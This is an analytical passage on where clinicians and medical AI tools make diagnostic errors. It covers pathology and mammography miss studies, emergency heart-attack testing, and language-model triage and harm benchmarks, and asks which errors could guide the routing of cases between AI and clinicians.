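*Digital pathology for reporting histopathology samples, including cancer screening samples* (Azam, Tsang and colleagues, 2024) compared microscopes with computer screens. Sixteen British pathologists, four in each of four specialties, read 2,024 cases. Each read every case in their specialty twice, once by each method, at least six weeks apart. When any reports on a case differed in a way that could affect treatment, the pathologists met to agree on the right answer. The two methods gave almost the same results, so the study is more useful here as a record of where pathologists go wrong, including on bowel polyps.

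The researchers tabulated 155 differences among 607 digestive-tract cases, counting only the kinds that occurred at least twice. The most common kind, with 37, was over whether a lesion was a hyperplastic polyp, which is usually harmless, or a sessile serrated lesion, which can turn into cancer. Dysplasia grading came second, with 32. Pathologists called high-grade dysplasia low-grade in 33 readings and made the opposite mistake in 16. *Digital Pathology* describes an earlier meta-analysis of 25 publications in which 57% of discordant results involved abnormal cell nuclei, dysplasia grading or malignancy, so other pathologists have difficulty with dysplasia too.

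A hospital learns the type of polyp only from the reading, but it already knows whether the sample came from bowel cancer screening. Of the 37 serrated-polyp differences, 31 arose in the 250 screening cases and 6 in the other 357, or about 12 per 100 screening cases and fewer than 2 per 100 others. This is presumably because screening yields many polyps. The request form would identify polyp samples more directly. The catalogue entry can therefore refer to the sample's source or the request form, since staff have both before the reading.

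Waiting for pathologists to ask for help would be less effective. In *What factors influence cellular pathologists' confidence in case reporting?*, Evans, Kimani and colleagues (2024) analysed how confident the pathologists in Azam and colleagues' study were in their diagnoses, on a scale from 1 to 7. Clinically important errors occurred in 3.6% of diagnoses with the top score and 12.8% of the rest. But pathologists gave the top score so often that 514 of the 765 errors had it. The published percentages imply that 33 errors with the top score were cases of high-grade dysplasia called low-grade. Azam and colleagues reported 33 errors of this kind in total, which suggests that the pathologists were fully confident every time they made one.

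These error rates are probably higher than those in ordinary work, because the researchers added difficult cases and the digestive-tract pathologists had only the standard stain and no colleague to consult. However, a pathologist who feels certain has no reason to order another stain or ask a colleague, so those safeguards would be least likely to catch confident errors.

### Second abnormalities, rare disease and tiredness

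Finding one abnormality makes a radiologist more likely to miss another. Eye-tracking suggests that radiologists often look at the second abnormality but fail to recognise it, whereas the traditional name for the error, satisfaction of search, implies that they stop looking too soon. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* cites an experiment in which readers had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. When a scan had several abnormalities, they more often looked at one too briefly to recognise it. The first finding can therefore serve as a warning, though it comes partway through the reading. Before sending out a report of an abnormality, a hospital could have AI check the scan for others.

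Radiologists also miss a larger share of cases when disease is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Karla Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a screening service's normal work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. They also knew during that session that they were in a study, which may account for some of the improvement.

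The rarity effect calls into question an assumption behind the inequality in the previous section, that a clinician's expected loss on one case doesn't depend on where the others go. If an AI tool cleared most normal mammograms, the rest would include a higher proportion of cancers, and radiologists might miss fewer of them. But Jia and colleagues warn that clinicians who see few normal cases may lose their sense of what normal looks like and start to overdiagnose. An error rate measured on the old case mix may therefore be wrong once routing begins.

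The evidence that tiredness makes readers miss more is weaker than one might expect. In *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy* (2010), Krupinski and colleagues tested 40 radiologists and trainees on 60 bone X-rays before and after a day's work. Given one X-ray with a fracture and one without, they would have ranked the fracture as more suspicious 88.5% of the time before work and 85.2% after it. A much larger British trial (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2016) found no sign that readers' attention faded over a batch of mammograms. The second reader went through each batch either in the same order as the first or in reverse, which meant that the two readers saw different women last. If readers missed more cancers late in a batch, reversing the order should have caught some of them. Among nearly 1.2 million women, the cancer detection rate was 0.88% with the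 order reversed and 0.87% without. Batches typically covered only about 35 women, so the result doesn't rule out fatigue over a whole day or night. Neither study found an increase in errors close to the jump from 3% to 20% in the previous section's invented overnight caseload.

### Heart attacks that nobody tested for

Second readings cannot catch a failure to order a test, because there is no result to review. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied such omissions using 246,265 emergency visits to one large American hospital from 2010 to 2015. Doctors tested for a blocked coronary artery, the usual cause of a heart attack, in 2.9% of visits. They used either a stress test, which monitors the heart under exertion, or catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries. Of those tests, 14.6% led to treatment with a stent (a tube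 that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive result.

Let b be a patient's true chance of a blockage, h the doctor's estimate of it, and t the level above which testing does more good than harm. The doctor should test when

b > t

but will actually test when

h > t − m

where m is any private benefit from testing, such as a fee. If doctors judge risk correctly, so that h = b, a positive m can only cause too many tests. Finding both too many tests in low-risk patients and too few in high-risk ones therefore points to mistaken estimates, not just to payment by the test.

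The researchers trained an algorithm to predict which tests would be positive from 16,405 pieces of information available at the start of a visit. They then looked at who had been tested among patients held back from training. Over-testing was easy to measure because tested patients have results. In the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1% of tests were positive, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Tests cost about $1.35 million for each year of life gained in the lowest-risk fifth, compared with $46,000 in the highest-risk fifth. The average was $89,714, below a common limit of $150,000, but 62% of tests exceeded that limit.

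Doctors tested only 38% of patients in the highest-risk group. That doesn't prove they made mistakes, since doctors can see how ill a patient looks and read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The algorithm had learned from patients whom doctors chose to test, and the untested patients may differ in ways the record doesn't show. Taken literally, its predictions implied 2,738 more positive tests among high-risk untested patients, about ten times the 266 that doctors had found in the held-back data. When the researchers added ECG tracings to the model, predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. Doctors had information that the algorithm lacked, so an audit that used the algorithm's predictions in place of the missing results would have counted many errors that doctors didn't make.

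Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of a blockage with heart damage among untested patients in the 30 days after their visits. These events followed 1.1% of all untested visits, but 8.3% of those in the two highest-risk groups, far above the 2% at which guidelines recommend considering a test. The true figures could be higher because, apart from deaths, the researchers saw only events treated within the same health system.

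Doctors seem not to have suspected a heart problem in many of the high-risk patients who went untested. They might instead have recognised the danger and decided that a patient was too frail for treatment, but a doctor with even a slight suspicion of heart trouble would normally order an ECG and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Among high-risk untested patients, 4.3% of those who had no ECG had an adverse event, as did 6.6% of those who had no troponin test.

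The researchers' last check came closest to an experiment, because some shifts tested more than others and which shift a patient met depended largely on when they arrived. More testing made no detectable difference to patients on average. But in the highest-risk group, patients who arrived during the highest-testing shifts were about a third less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the lowest-testing ones, a difference of roughly 2.5 percentage points. Better care in other ways is an unlikely explanation, because it should have helped lower-risk patients too. The method can't show how many patients doctors should have tested. Depending on the assumptions, the number of missing tests ranged from 16% to almost 100% of the number actually done. Insurance records from 4.4 million Medicare visits also showed both kinds of error, though without the evidence from shifts.

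Doctors gave too much weight to symptoms typical of a heart attack and too little to past laboratory results and vital signs. They were 16 percentage points more likely to test patients with chest pain than other patients with the same predicted risk. The model that best predicted whom they tested used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted the test results used 224. Most of the people they overlooked were high-risk patients without a typical symptom. A nurse records the main symptom on arrival and the algorithm uses no later information, so a hospital could identify these patients before the doctor decides whether to test them. The ECG result is a good reason to alert the doctor to these patients rather than let the algorithm order tests alone. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also favour combining the algorithm's predictions with what doctors know.

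### Whether the errors are too variable to catalogue

Jia and colleagues left human failure modes out of COBIx partly because they considered the situations in which pathologists struggle too variable and poorly defined. The study they cited for pathologists' errors, by Azam and colleagues, can be used to test that because it reports how many of the four pathologists were wrong on each digestive-tract case. The pathologists made 144 clinically important errors in 2,428 readings under the microscope. The last column below shows what would be expected if those errors were spread randomly across cases.

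| Pathologists wrong, out of four | Cases observed | Cases expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 513 | 475 |
| One | 59 | 120 |
| Two | 22 | 11 |
| Three or four | 13 | 0.5 |

Errors clustered heavily on particular cases. A weak pathologist among the four couldn't produce this pattern, because that would add errors made by one person, not errors shared by three. The count may understate the clustering, since a mistake all four made would leave no disagreement to investigate. But 59 of the 144 errors were made by one pathologist alone, so the case doesn't explain every error.

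Repeated readings distinguish errors that a reader would make again from lapses that the reader might avoid on a second look. *Errors in visual search* (Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, 2025) calls these deterministic and stochastic errors. In Azam and colleagues' study, pathologists made 767 errors across all specialties, and in 326 pairs of readings the same pathologist gave conflicting diagnoses. If one diagnosis in each conflicting pair was right, about 440 of the errors came from pairs in which the pathologist was wrong both times. Radiologists may be less consistent. Brady cites a study in which three specialists re-read 60 abdominal scans and had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' earlier reports and 32% of their own.

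Clinicians' errors are therefore regular enough to catalogue, at least in part, but only some of the patterns help decide who should handle a case. The most promising are errors tied to kinds of cases that staff can identify before diagnosis, for example by a screening referral or the absence of chest pain. Many kinds can't be identified that way. Azam and colleagues classed cases as difficult partly by the disease present, which is known only after diagnosis.

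For errors tied to the individual, the feature would be the name of the clinician on duty. Hospitals always know the name but rarely have enough data to use it. A pathologist who makes 30 errors in 600 cases has an error rate of 5%, with a margin of nearly two percentage points either way, and those 30 errors may include only a few on any one kind of lesion. Years of experience are easier to record but a less reliable guide. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study, more experienced doctors matched tests to risk better. Evans and colleagues, however, found that pathologists with 10 to 20 years' experience were less confident than colleagues with either less or more experience, and confidence is only loosely related to accuracy.

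Working conditions are easy to observe, since a rota shows the hour, the shift and the workload. In the hospital Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied, the lowest-testing shifts tested 5.8% of the highest-risk patients, while the highest-testing shifts tested 32.3%. The lowest-testing shifts also tested fewer low-risk patients, 0.4% compared with 3.0%. A rule requiring low-testing shifts to test more would therefore add useless tests along with useful ones, unless it also accounted for each patient's risk.

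The same data weaken Jia and colleagues' case for leaving the human list out of COBIx. The tool can't help with serrated polyps, but its urgent and non-urgent classes separate high-grade from low-grade dysplasia, the distinction on which pathologists were confidently wrong, usually in the more dangerous direction. An "urgent" output on a slide that a pathologist has called low-grade could prompt a second look, if COBIx grades dysplasia more accurately than pathologists do on those slides.

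## Validation studies: how image-reading AI errs on cases it was built for

An AI tool's mistakes are easier to collect than a clinician's, because researchers can run the program on thousands of stored images whose answers they already have. A validation study of this kind usually reports one sensitivity and one specificity. To turn the wrong outputs into catalogue entries, someone has to work out what the cases have in common. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, tried three methods:

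- Specialists list subgroups in advance, label the test images accordingly and compare error rates.
- A specialist looks through the wrong outputs for a pattern.
- A program groups images that look alike to the AI, and a specialist examines the groups with the most errors.

The first method finds only weaknesses that somebody thought to look for. The second depends on what the specialist notices and can easily overlook a rare disease. The third needs less of a specialist's time but works only if the AI's internal representation separates the important subgroups.

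### How a good score hides a bad subgroup

A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look and behave differently. If the labels don't separate these types, the largest group dominates the overall score, and the AI can do badly on a small group without anyone noticing. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. In one of their examples, a radiologist sorted the hip fractures in a test set by appearance. The numbers of misses below are calculated from the published sensitivities.

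| Fractures | Number | Sensitivity | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 38 | 90.0% | about 4 |
| All others | 605 | about 98.7% | about 8 |
| All | 643 | 98.1% | about 12 |

The 38 subtle fractures made up 6% of all fractures but about a third of those the program missed. Even if it had missed all 38, its overall sensitivity would still have been about 93%.

A radiologist reviewing a chest X-ray program's errors noticed that many of the missed cases of pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung, showed no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, and 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had one. Given one film with a pneumothorax and one without, the program would have scored the first as more likely to show a pneumothorax 87% of the time overall. The figure was 94% for patients with a drain but only 77% for those without one, who were untreated and so in the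 most danger.

Staff can see whether a patient has a chest drain before anyone interprets the film, which meets one of the conditions for a routing rule. But a rule that sent every film without a drain to a radiologist would leave the AI with patients whose doctors already know about the pneumothorax. The AI's weakness on films without a drain is therefore a reason to retrain it or not to use it.

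Automatic grouping found the same problem. Only 17% of the pneumothoraces in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. On upper-limb X-rays, however, the method didn't find useful groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that grouping can fail because training teaches a network to ignore differences in how a scanner produced the image, so images that the scanner has subtly degraded may not end up in the same group. Comparing recorded categories won't find them either, because hospital records don't describe such differences. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise warns that clinically important failures don't always match the categories available to developers, which are the ones a hospital could most easily use in a routing rule.

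### The Korean study of missed breast cancers

In *Invasive Breast Cancers Missed by AI Screening of Mammograms* (Radiology, June 2025), Ok Hee Woo, Sung Eun Song and colleagues at Korea University studied the cancers that a mammography program missed. They ran Insight MMG, made by the Korean company Lunit, on the mammograms of 1,082 women diagnosed with 1,097 invasive cancers between 2014 and 2020. They left out ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts.

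A cancer counted as missed if the program did not mark its location, as Yee, in *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses*, explained. The program missed 154, or 14%. Three radiologists who didn't know which cancers these were classed each one as "actionable" or "under threshold". They judged 95 of the 154 misses, or 62%, to be actionable. Readers who did know then looked for reasons:

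| Main reason for an actionable miss | Cancers |
|---|---|
| Dense tissue hid the tumour | 56 |
| Tumour lay outside the usual glandular area | 22 |
| Tissue looked distorted, without a distinct mass | 12 |
| Calcium specks were faint and shapeless | 5 |

According to Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers*, the tumours outside the glandular area were mostly in the fat behind the gland or beneath the nipple.

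The 62% may overstate radiologists' performance because every woman in the study had cancer, and radiologists find more cancers when they expect them, as the previous section described. "Actionable" also doesn't mean that a radiologist had acted at the time. Song said in RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* that radiologists had also missed about a third of the cancers the AI missed.

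*New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis* (Hall, 2025) reports that women whose cancers the program missed were younger than those whose cancers it detected, with an average age of 49.7 years against 55.1. Tumours of 2 cm or less made up 81.8% of the missed cancers and 61% of the detected ones, which implies that the program missed about 18% of the small tumours and 7% of the larger ones. By the same arithmetic, it missed about 16% of cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes in the armpit and 9% of those that had.

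The miss rate also varied with the tumour's biology. It was 17.2% for luminal cancers, which respond to hormones; 14.5% for triple-negative cancers, which lack the three receptors that doctors test for; and 9% for HER2-positive cancers, which are rich in the HER2 receptor. Song attributes the difference to luminal tumours leaving subtler signs, whereas HER2-positive tumours often come with visible calcium specks and triple-negative ones tend to form a bulky mass.

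These findings help radiologists understand the tool, but few of them could decide who reads a mammogram:

| Feature more common among missed cancers, or given as a reason for a miss | When the hospital knows it |
|---|---|
| Younger age | Before the examination |
| Dense breasts | From an earlier mammogram, or from software that measures density on the new one |
| Distorted tissue or faint calcium specks | When someone notices them on the image |
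| Small size or unusual location | After someone finds the tumour |
| Luminal subtype, low grade or slow cell division | After a biopsy |
| No spread to the lymph nodes | After further tests or surgery |

Only the first two could trigger a routing rule. Age is a weak trigger because an average difference of five years leaves a large overlap between the groups. Every mammogram includes some tissue behind the gland and beneath the nipple, so location can't determine who reads an image, but it can guide the reading. Song recommends that radiologists look at the AI's output first and then re-examine the areas where the AI is weak.

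Breast density is the most promising feature, but the count of 56 doesn't show how often the program fails in dense breasts. More than 70% of the women in the study had dense breasts, so many of the missed cancers would have been in dense breasts even if density made no difference. The study also can't show how many false alarms the program raises in dense breasts, because all the women in it had cancer.

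### Whether the density finding holds elsewhere

A second Korean study tested the same product on ordinary screening patients. Yee reported in *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection* that the program missed 15 of the 148 cancers (10.1%) among 24,543 women, and that misses were more common in women with dense breasts. The researchers pointed out that the program was also handicapped because, unlike radiologists, it did not compare a mammogram with earlier ones.

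*Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, describes a 2021 study in which another company's tool, Transpara, showed a similar pattern, missing seven cancers, six of them in dense breasts. But in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI tool missed eight of 95 cancers, and none of the eight was in a dense breast. Only 15 of the 95 cancers were in dense breasts, so even if density made no difference, all eight misses would fall in non-dense breasts about one time in four. *Performance of a Screening Mammography AI Algorithm Repurposed for Symptomatic Mammography* also found no significant difference by density, but it included only 15 malignancies.

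Density probably makes cancers harder for these programs to find. The two studies that found no such effect are too small to rule it out. The size of the effect is less certain and may differ between products and populations. The main Korean study used version 1.1.7.3 of Lunit's software and the screening study used version 1.1.7.1, so neither shows what a substantially newer version would miss. A hospital that based a density rule on these results might guard against a weakness the company has since corrected, or overlook one that an update introduced.

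### Prostate cancers missed by a pathology tool

In pathology, specialists can also sort missed tumours by how they look under the microscope. Paige Prostate classifies digital slides of prostate biopsies as suspicious or not suspicious. In September 2021 it became the first AI pathology product the US regulator approved, according to *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*.

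That same year, Perincheri, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection*, ran it on 1,876 cores, the thin cylinders of tissue that a biopsy needle removes, from 118 patients at Yale. The program classified 46 cores as not suspicious although pathologists had reported cancer or atypical glands. When specialists reviewed them, most turned out not to be failures of recognition:

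| What the specialists found | Cores |
|---|---|
| The scanned slice did not contain the abnormal tissue | 19 |
| The scan was unreadable | 16 |
| The program missed atypical glands | 6 |
| The program missed cancer | 5 |

Two of the five missed cancers were of the foamy gland variety, whose cells can look harmless. Hormone treatment had altered the third cancer. The fourth was a small area of cancer growing along a nerve, and the fifth was a tiny area that showed up better in deeper slices. But the program flagged at least one other foamy gland cancer, so its miss rate for that variety was at most two in three and may have been much lower.

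da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system*, tested the program on 579 samples from 100 patients in Brazil. It missed two cancers. One resembled atrophy, a harmless shrinking of the glands, and the other had spread outside the prostate and along a nerve. Of its 27 false alarms, 15 involved harmless atrophy. Atrophy therefore seems to confuse the program in both directions, though the evidence for one of the directions is a single tumour.

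A later version has been tested in routine work at three English hospitals. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) reports 17 false negatives in 990 cases. Fifteen were borderline findings, which pathologists considered suspicious but not conclusive and which the program is not trained to recognise separately. Only two were definite cancers, too few to show whether foamy gland tumours or atrophy still cause errors.

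The small number of missed cancers doesn't prove that the new version is better. Browning and colleagues counted whole cases, so a program that misses cancer in one core but flags another core from the same patient is scored as correct. The reference standard was the diagnosis of a pathologist who had seen the AI's output, so any cancer that both missed would also have counted as a correct result. Paige staff co-wrote all three studies, although Browning and colleagues kept the company out of the data analysis.

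Rare tumours are hard to study even in a large sample. A variety that accounts for 1% of prostate cancers would appear in about four of the Yale study's 438 cancerous cores. If the program missed two of those four, its true miss rate for that variety could plausibly be anything from 7% to 93%. Bigger archives would help. In *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026), a different program missed 150 of 4,133 cancerous cores, which is enough to compare varieties usefully if pathologists label all the cores and not just the missed ones.

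### Grading errors by their effect on the patient

Evans and Snead argued in 2024 that, besides counting errors, researchers should describe the pathology involved in each one and how the error affected the patient. The pathology means the disease that the AI missed, its size and its location. They would grade the effect on the patient either by severity, from none to severe, or by the change in care, such as a delayed diagnosis or a missed treatment.

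The most harmful problem in the Yale study was unreadable scans, which a catalogue of tumour varieties alone would have left out. The missed cancers mattered less. Four of the five patients with a missed cancer had more extensive or higher-grade disease in other cores, which the program flagged. The fifth was already under surveillance for a small, low-grade cancer, so Perincheri and colleagues thought that none of the five misses was likely to have changed treatment. Of the 16 unreadable scans, the program warned that seven looked unusual but classified the other nine as not suspicious without any warning. If no one had looked at those nine, at least two patients with cancer would have received a benign diagnosis.

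Evans and colleagues used this kind of grading to conclude that few of the misses by IGUANA, the bowel biopsy program, would have harmed patients. The most common reason was that another biopsy from the same patient showed the disease. They judged that 57% of the missed slides would have led to harm if each had been the patient's only slide. A hospital knows how many samples a patient has before anyone reads them, so it could send single-sample cases to a pathologist without knowing which diseases the program tends to miss.

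Such grades are hard to pool across studies because studies define serious errors differently. Evans and Snead cite a review of 116 studies of pathologists' errors that found 81 definitions of a major discrepancy. One remedy is to set the definition before seeing the results. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) classed an error as clinically significant if a model mistook benign tissue for cancer of the second-lowest grade or above, or the reverse, and contradicted both pathologists. Many products have no such analysis. Another team surveyed 100 AI radiology products on the European market and found that 64 had no peer-reviewed evidence, and only 18 had studies that looked beyond technical performance and accuracy.

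### Why the same errors recur

Some errors arise because the training data contained too few examples of a particular variety of cancer or polyp. IGUANA missed one bowel cancer made up mostly of signet ring cells, an unusual form in which a drop of mucus pushes each cell's nucleus to one side. It also missed 11 slides of a type of harmless polyp that lacks the usual saw-tooth outline the program relied on to recognise such polyps. Adding more examples to the training data may fix these errors. A routing rule is less likely to, because the variety isn't known until a pathologist has read the slide.

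Other errors come from incidental cues, such as the chest drain, that accompany the disease in the training data. UChicago Medicine's *Artificial intelligence models to analyze cancer images can take shortcuts* describes a 2021 study in which programs could tell from a tissue image which hospital had submitted it. If one hospital treats sicker patients, a program can do well by recognising the hospital, then fail when used elsewhere. A researcher quoted by the University of Warwick compared a similar shortcut, predicting a genetic mutation from features that often accompany it, to predicting rain from umbrellas. The errors occur in patients who have only the disease or only the cue. Once identified, the cue may be practical to use for routing cases, because staff or software can often see it in advance.

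Image flaws too slight to fail the quality check cause a third kind of error. A blurred slide is technically outside the tool's scope, but a program that accepts it will issue a result as usual. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*, an AI tool wrongly cleared 22 slides. Three of them showed high-grade cancer, and in all three the tissue was crushed and folded. Healthcare in Europe's *Lab-trained pathology AI meets real world* reports that a stray piece of another patient's tissue on a slide can also confuse AI. Better quality checks would catch some of these cases, but for some tools they would leave most errors uncaught. Of the 218 slides that IGUANA missed, pathologists rated only 6 as poor in quality. On some of the others, the program had correctly marked a small abnormal area but classified the slide as normal because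 the rest of it was healthy.

AI can also learn human mistakes from its training labels. In the upper-limb X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, only 60% of the films showing worn joints were labeled abnormal. The program they trained on those labels ranked such films correctly 76% of the time, compared with 91% for abnormal films in general. Similarly, an AI tool trained on diagnoses from the pathologists in the previous section, who confidently called high-grade dysplasia low-grade, would probably make the same mistake. A validation study that used similar diagnoses as its reference standard would count that mistake as correct.

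Mistakes in the labels can also make an AI tool look worse than it is. In Brazil, Paige Prostate flagged 39 samples that two pathologists had agreed were benign. Further staining and review showed that 11 contained cancer or another lesion that needed follow-up. Ten of the slides counted as misses for IGUANA were actually normal or had only insignificant changes. A specialist therefore has to recheck each apparent error before it goes into the catalogue.

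### Errors made with high confidence

If an AI tool's confidence were always low when it was wrong, a hospital could ignore the catalogue of failure modes and send every low-confidence case to a clinician. This would sometimes work. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, the cases in which a program's mistakes misled pathologists all had low confidence scores, and many showed artefacts or awkwardly cut tissue.

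Mammography programs have made more confident errors. In the Korean screening study, the program gave about 23,000 women a score below 10%, which counted as negative. Fifteen of them had cancer, a tenth of all the cancers in the study. A negative result was still right more than 99.9% of the time, mainly because cancer is rare.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a program that gave scores of up to 10 and missed 13 cancers. Eight of these scored 9, one scored 7 and one scored 6. A confidence rule that sent all scores from 6 to 9 to a radiologist would give the radiologist a chance to find those ten. One woman scored 10, but because of a finding in her other breast. The remaining two cancers scored 2, and one was a high-grade tumour without oestrogen or HER2 receptors, a type that often grows quickly. To send those two to a radiologist, the hospital would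 have to lower the cut-off so far that radiologists would also read a large share of healthy women's mammograms.

In a similar case from the main Korean study, a 42-year-old woman with no symptoms had a 1.1 cm invasive cancer with an irregular, spiky outline. All three radiologists rated it as suspicious, but the program scored it too low to mark because dense tissue lay over the tumour. A rule based on the score alone would have let the AI clear her mammogram, whereas a rule based on breast density would have sent it to a radiologist.

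## Test cases: how language models err on medical questions

Large language models are programs trained on vast amounts of text to write plausible continuations. Their failure modes are harder to catalogue than those of a program that reads one kind of image, partly because their scope is vague. For example, ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises the public on how urgently to see a clinician. It accepts questions about any condition, including emergencies, so hardly any medical question is clearly out of scope.

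Language models can also give different answers to the same question. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems in early July 2026 and again about ten days later. The two answers were clinically consistent for 94% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 85% with Grok 4.1. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the difference was random, because a company can change the model behind a product name without telling users. A catalogue entry for a language model therefore needs the model's name, the date, the exact wording of the question and the number of repeats.

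### What each kind of test can show

Researchers mostly use four designs, often in combination.

| Design | What it can show about a recurring failure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases with known answers | Whether the model errs on a given kind of case | The author has already picked out the relevant facts |
| Pairs of cases that differ in one irrelevant detail | Whether that detail causes the error | No indication of how often the detail occurs in practice |
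| Simulated conversations | Whether the model uses information that arrives gradually | Simulated patients may not talk like real ones |
| Specialist grading of harm | Which errors could hurt a patient, including missing advice | Potential harm is a judgment, not an outcome |

The first weakness is easy to underestimate when a model is tested on physicians' notes. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) discusses a comparison in which an OpenAI model outperformed emergency physicians on real cases. Even the limited information available at the start of each case came from such notes, whereas a patient typing into a chatbot may not know which details matter.

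Testing a model on many versions of the same case can also mislead. Although researchers can learn a lot about how a model handles one asthma case by writing sixteen versions of it, they learn very little about how the model handles asthma in general.

### Missing advice and invented facts

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of harm, found that language models' severe errors are mostly omissions. The study used 100 cases built from questions that doctors had sent to specialists in ten fields. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. A model made an error of omission if it left out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommended one rated 3 or lower. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed that it was.

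The 2026 version of the study tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Depending on the system, errors that could cause severe harm occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have been such an error in 37% of cases. The clinical tools made the fewest severe errors, and more than 80% of severe errors were omissions.

Some of these omissions may reflect the grading. The automated grader often marked an action as missing when the model only implied it, and many omitted actions were counselling or follow-up, which a specialist might leave to the patient's own doctor. Asking for a complete plan lowered the clinical tools' scores but raised the general models' scores, so a hospital could reduce some omissions by changing its instructions to the model.

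*IatroBench* (2026) shows the same imbalance in six models. On its scale, where higher is worse, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for harm by omission and 0.09 for harm by commission. Claude Opus averaged 0.79 and 0.16. A Claude Opus model also did the scoring, so Claude Opus's lower omission score is somewhat suspect.

An omission can be hard to spot because every sentence in the answer may be defensible. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a patient with heart disease who asked whether occasional chest tightness was anxiety. The model replied that the symptoms fitted anxiety, then listed warning signs that would need emergency care. Clinicians judged this a mistake because the patient's history called for immediate advice on how urgently to be seen, but the model made urgent care a secondary point, needed only if warning signs appeared.

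It isn't clear how far omissions have declined. According to PPC Land, GPT-5 made 14.5 severe errors per 100 cases on an earlier version of Wu and colleagues' benchmark, and Gemini 2.5 Flash made 11.8. The researchers have since revised the benchmark, so its newer figures can't be used to establish a trend.

There is less evidence about invented facts in current models. *MedFailBench* (2026) lists fabricated evidence among the failures to look for but gives no rates for individual models. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* (Sussan, Brawley and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of 35.5% to 63% for invented content in radiology applications. In the paper's own test, run in July 2024, GPT-4 with Vision, a model released in 2023, got 7 of 29 brain and spine cases wrong. In all seven, the model attributed at least 70% of its answer to the image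 and the rest to the patient's history. Such a high share for the image might serve as a warning sign, but it is available only once the model has answered, and nobody has shown that the model's percentages describe how it reached its diagnosis.

### Emergencies told to wait

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported the best-known test of urgency advice in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They then made 16 versions of each of the resulting 60, varying the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether care was hard to reach. ChatGPT Health had to assign each of the 960 messages one of four levels of urgency.

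It under-triaged 33 of the 64 definite emergencies, or 52%, by advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All 64 came from just two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. Ramaswamy and colleagues broke down the results in their supplement:

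| Scenario | Under-triaged, symptoms and history only | Under-triaged, with test results |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The failure concerned patients who were getting worse but did not yet look critically ill, so listing it under "emergencies" would be much too broad. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health noted that carbon dioxide was building up in the blood, then discounted this because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

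Even the asthma result may depend on how the researchers asked the question. In their reply, *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) used their own version of the asthma case to test five models, running each one 25 times in each of two formats. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to answer with a single letter from A to D, and all 25 times when it could answer freely. Gemini 3 Flash's count rose from 6 to 25 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0 to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

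The pattern reversed with the original prompts. On 16 versions of the asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so only 7 times. The prompt format affects the recommendations, but these results don't show that free text is generally safer or that one company's models are generally safer than another's.

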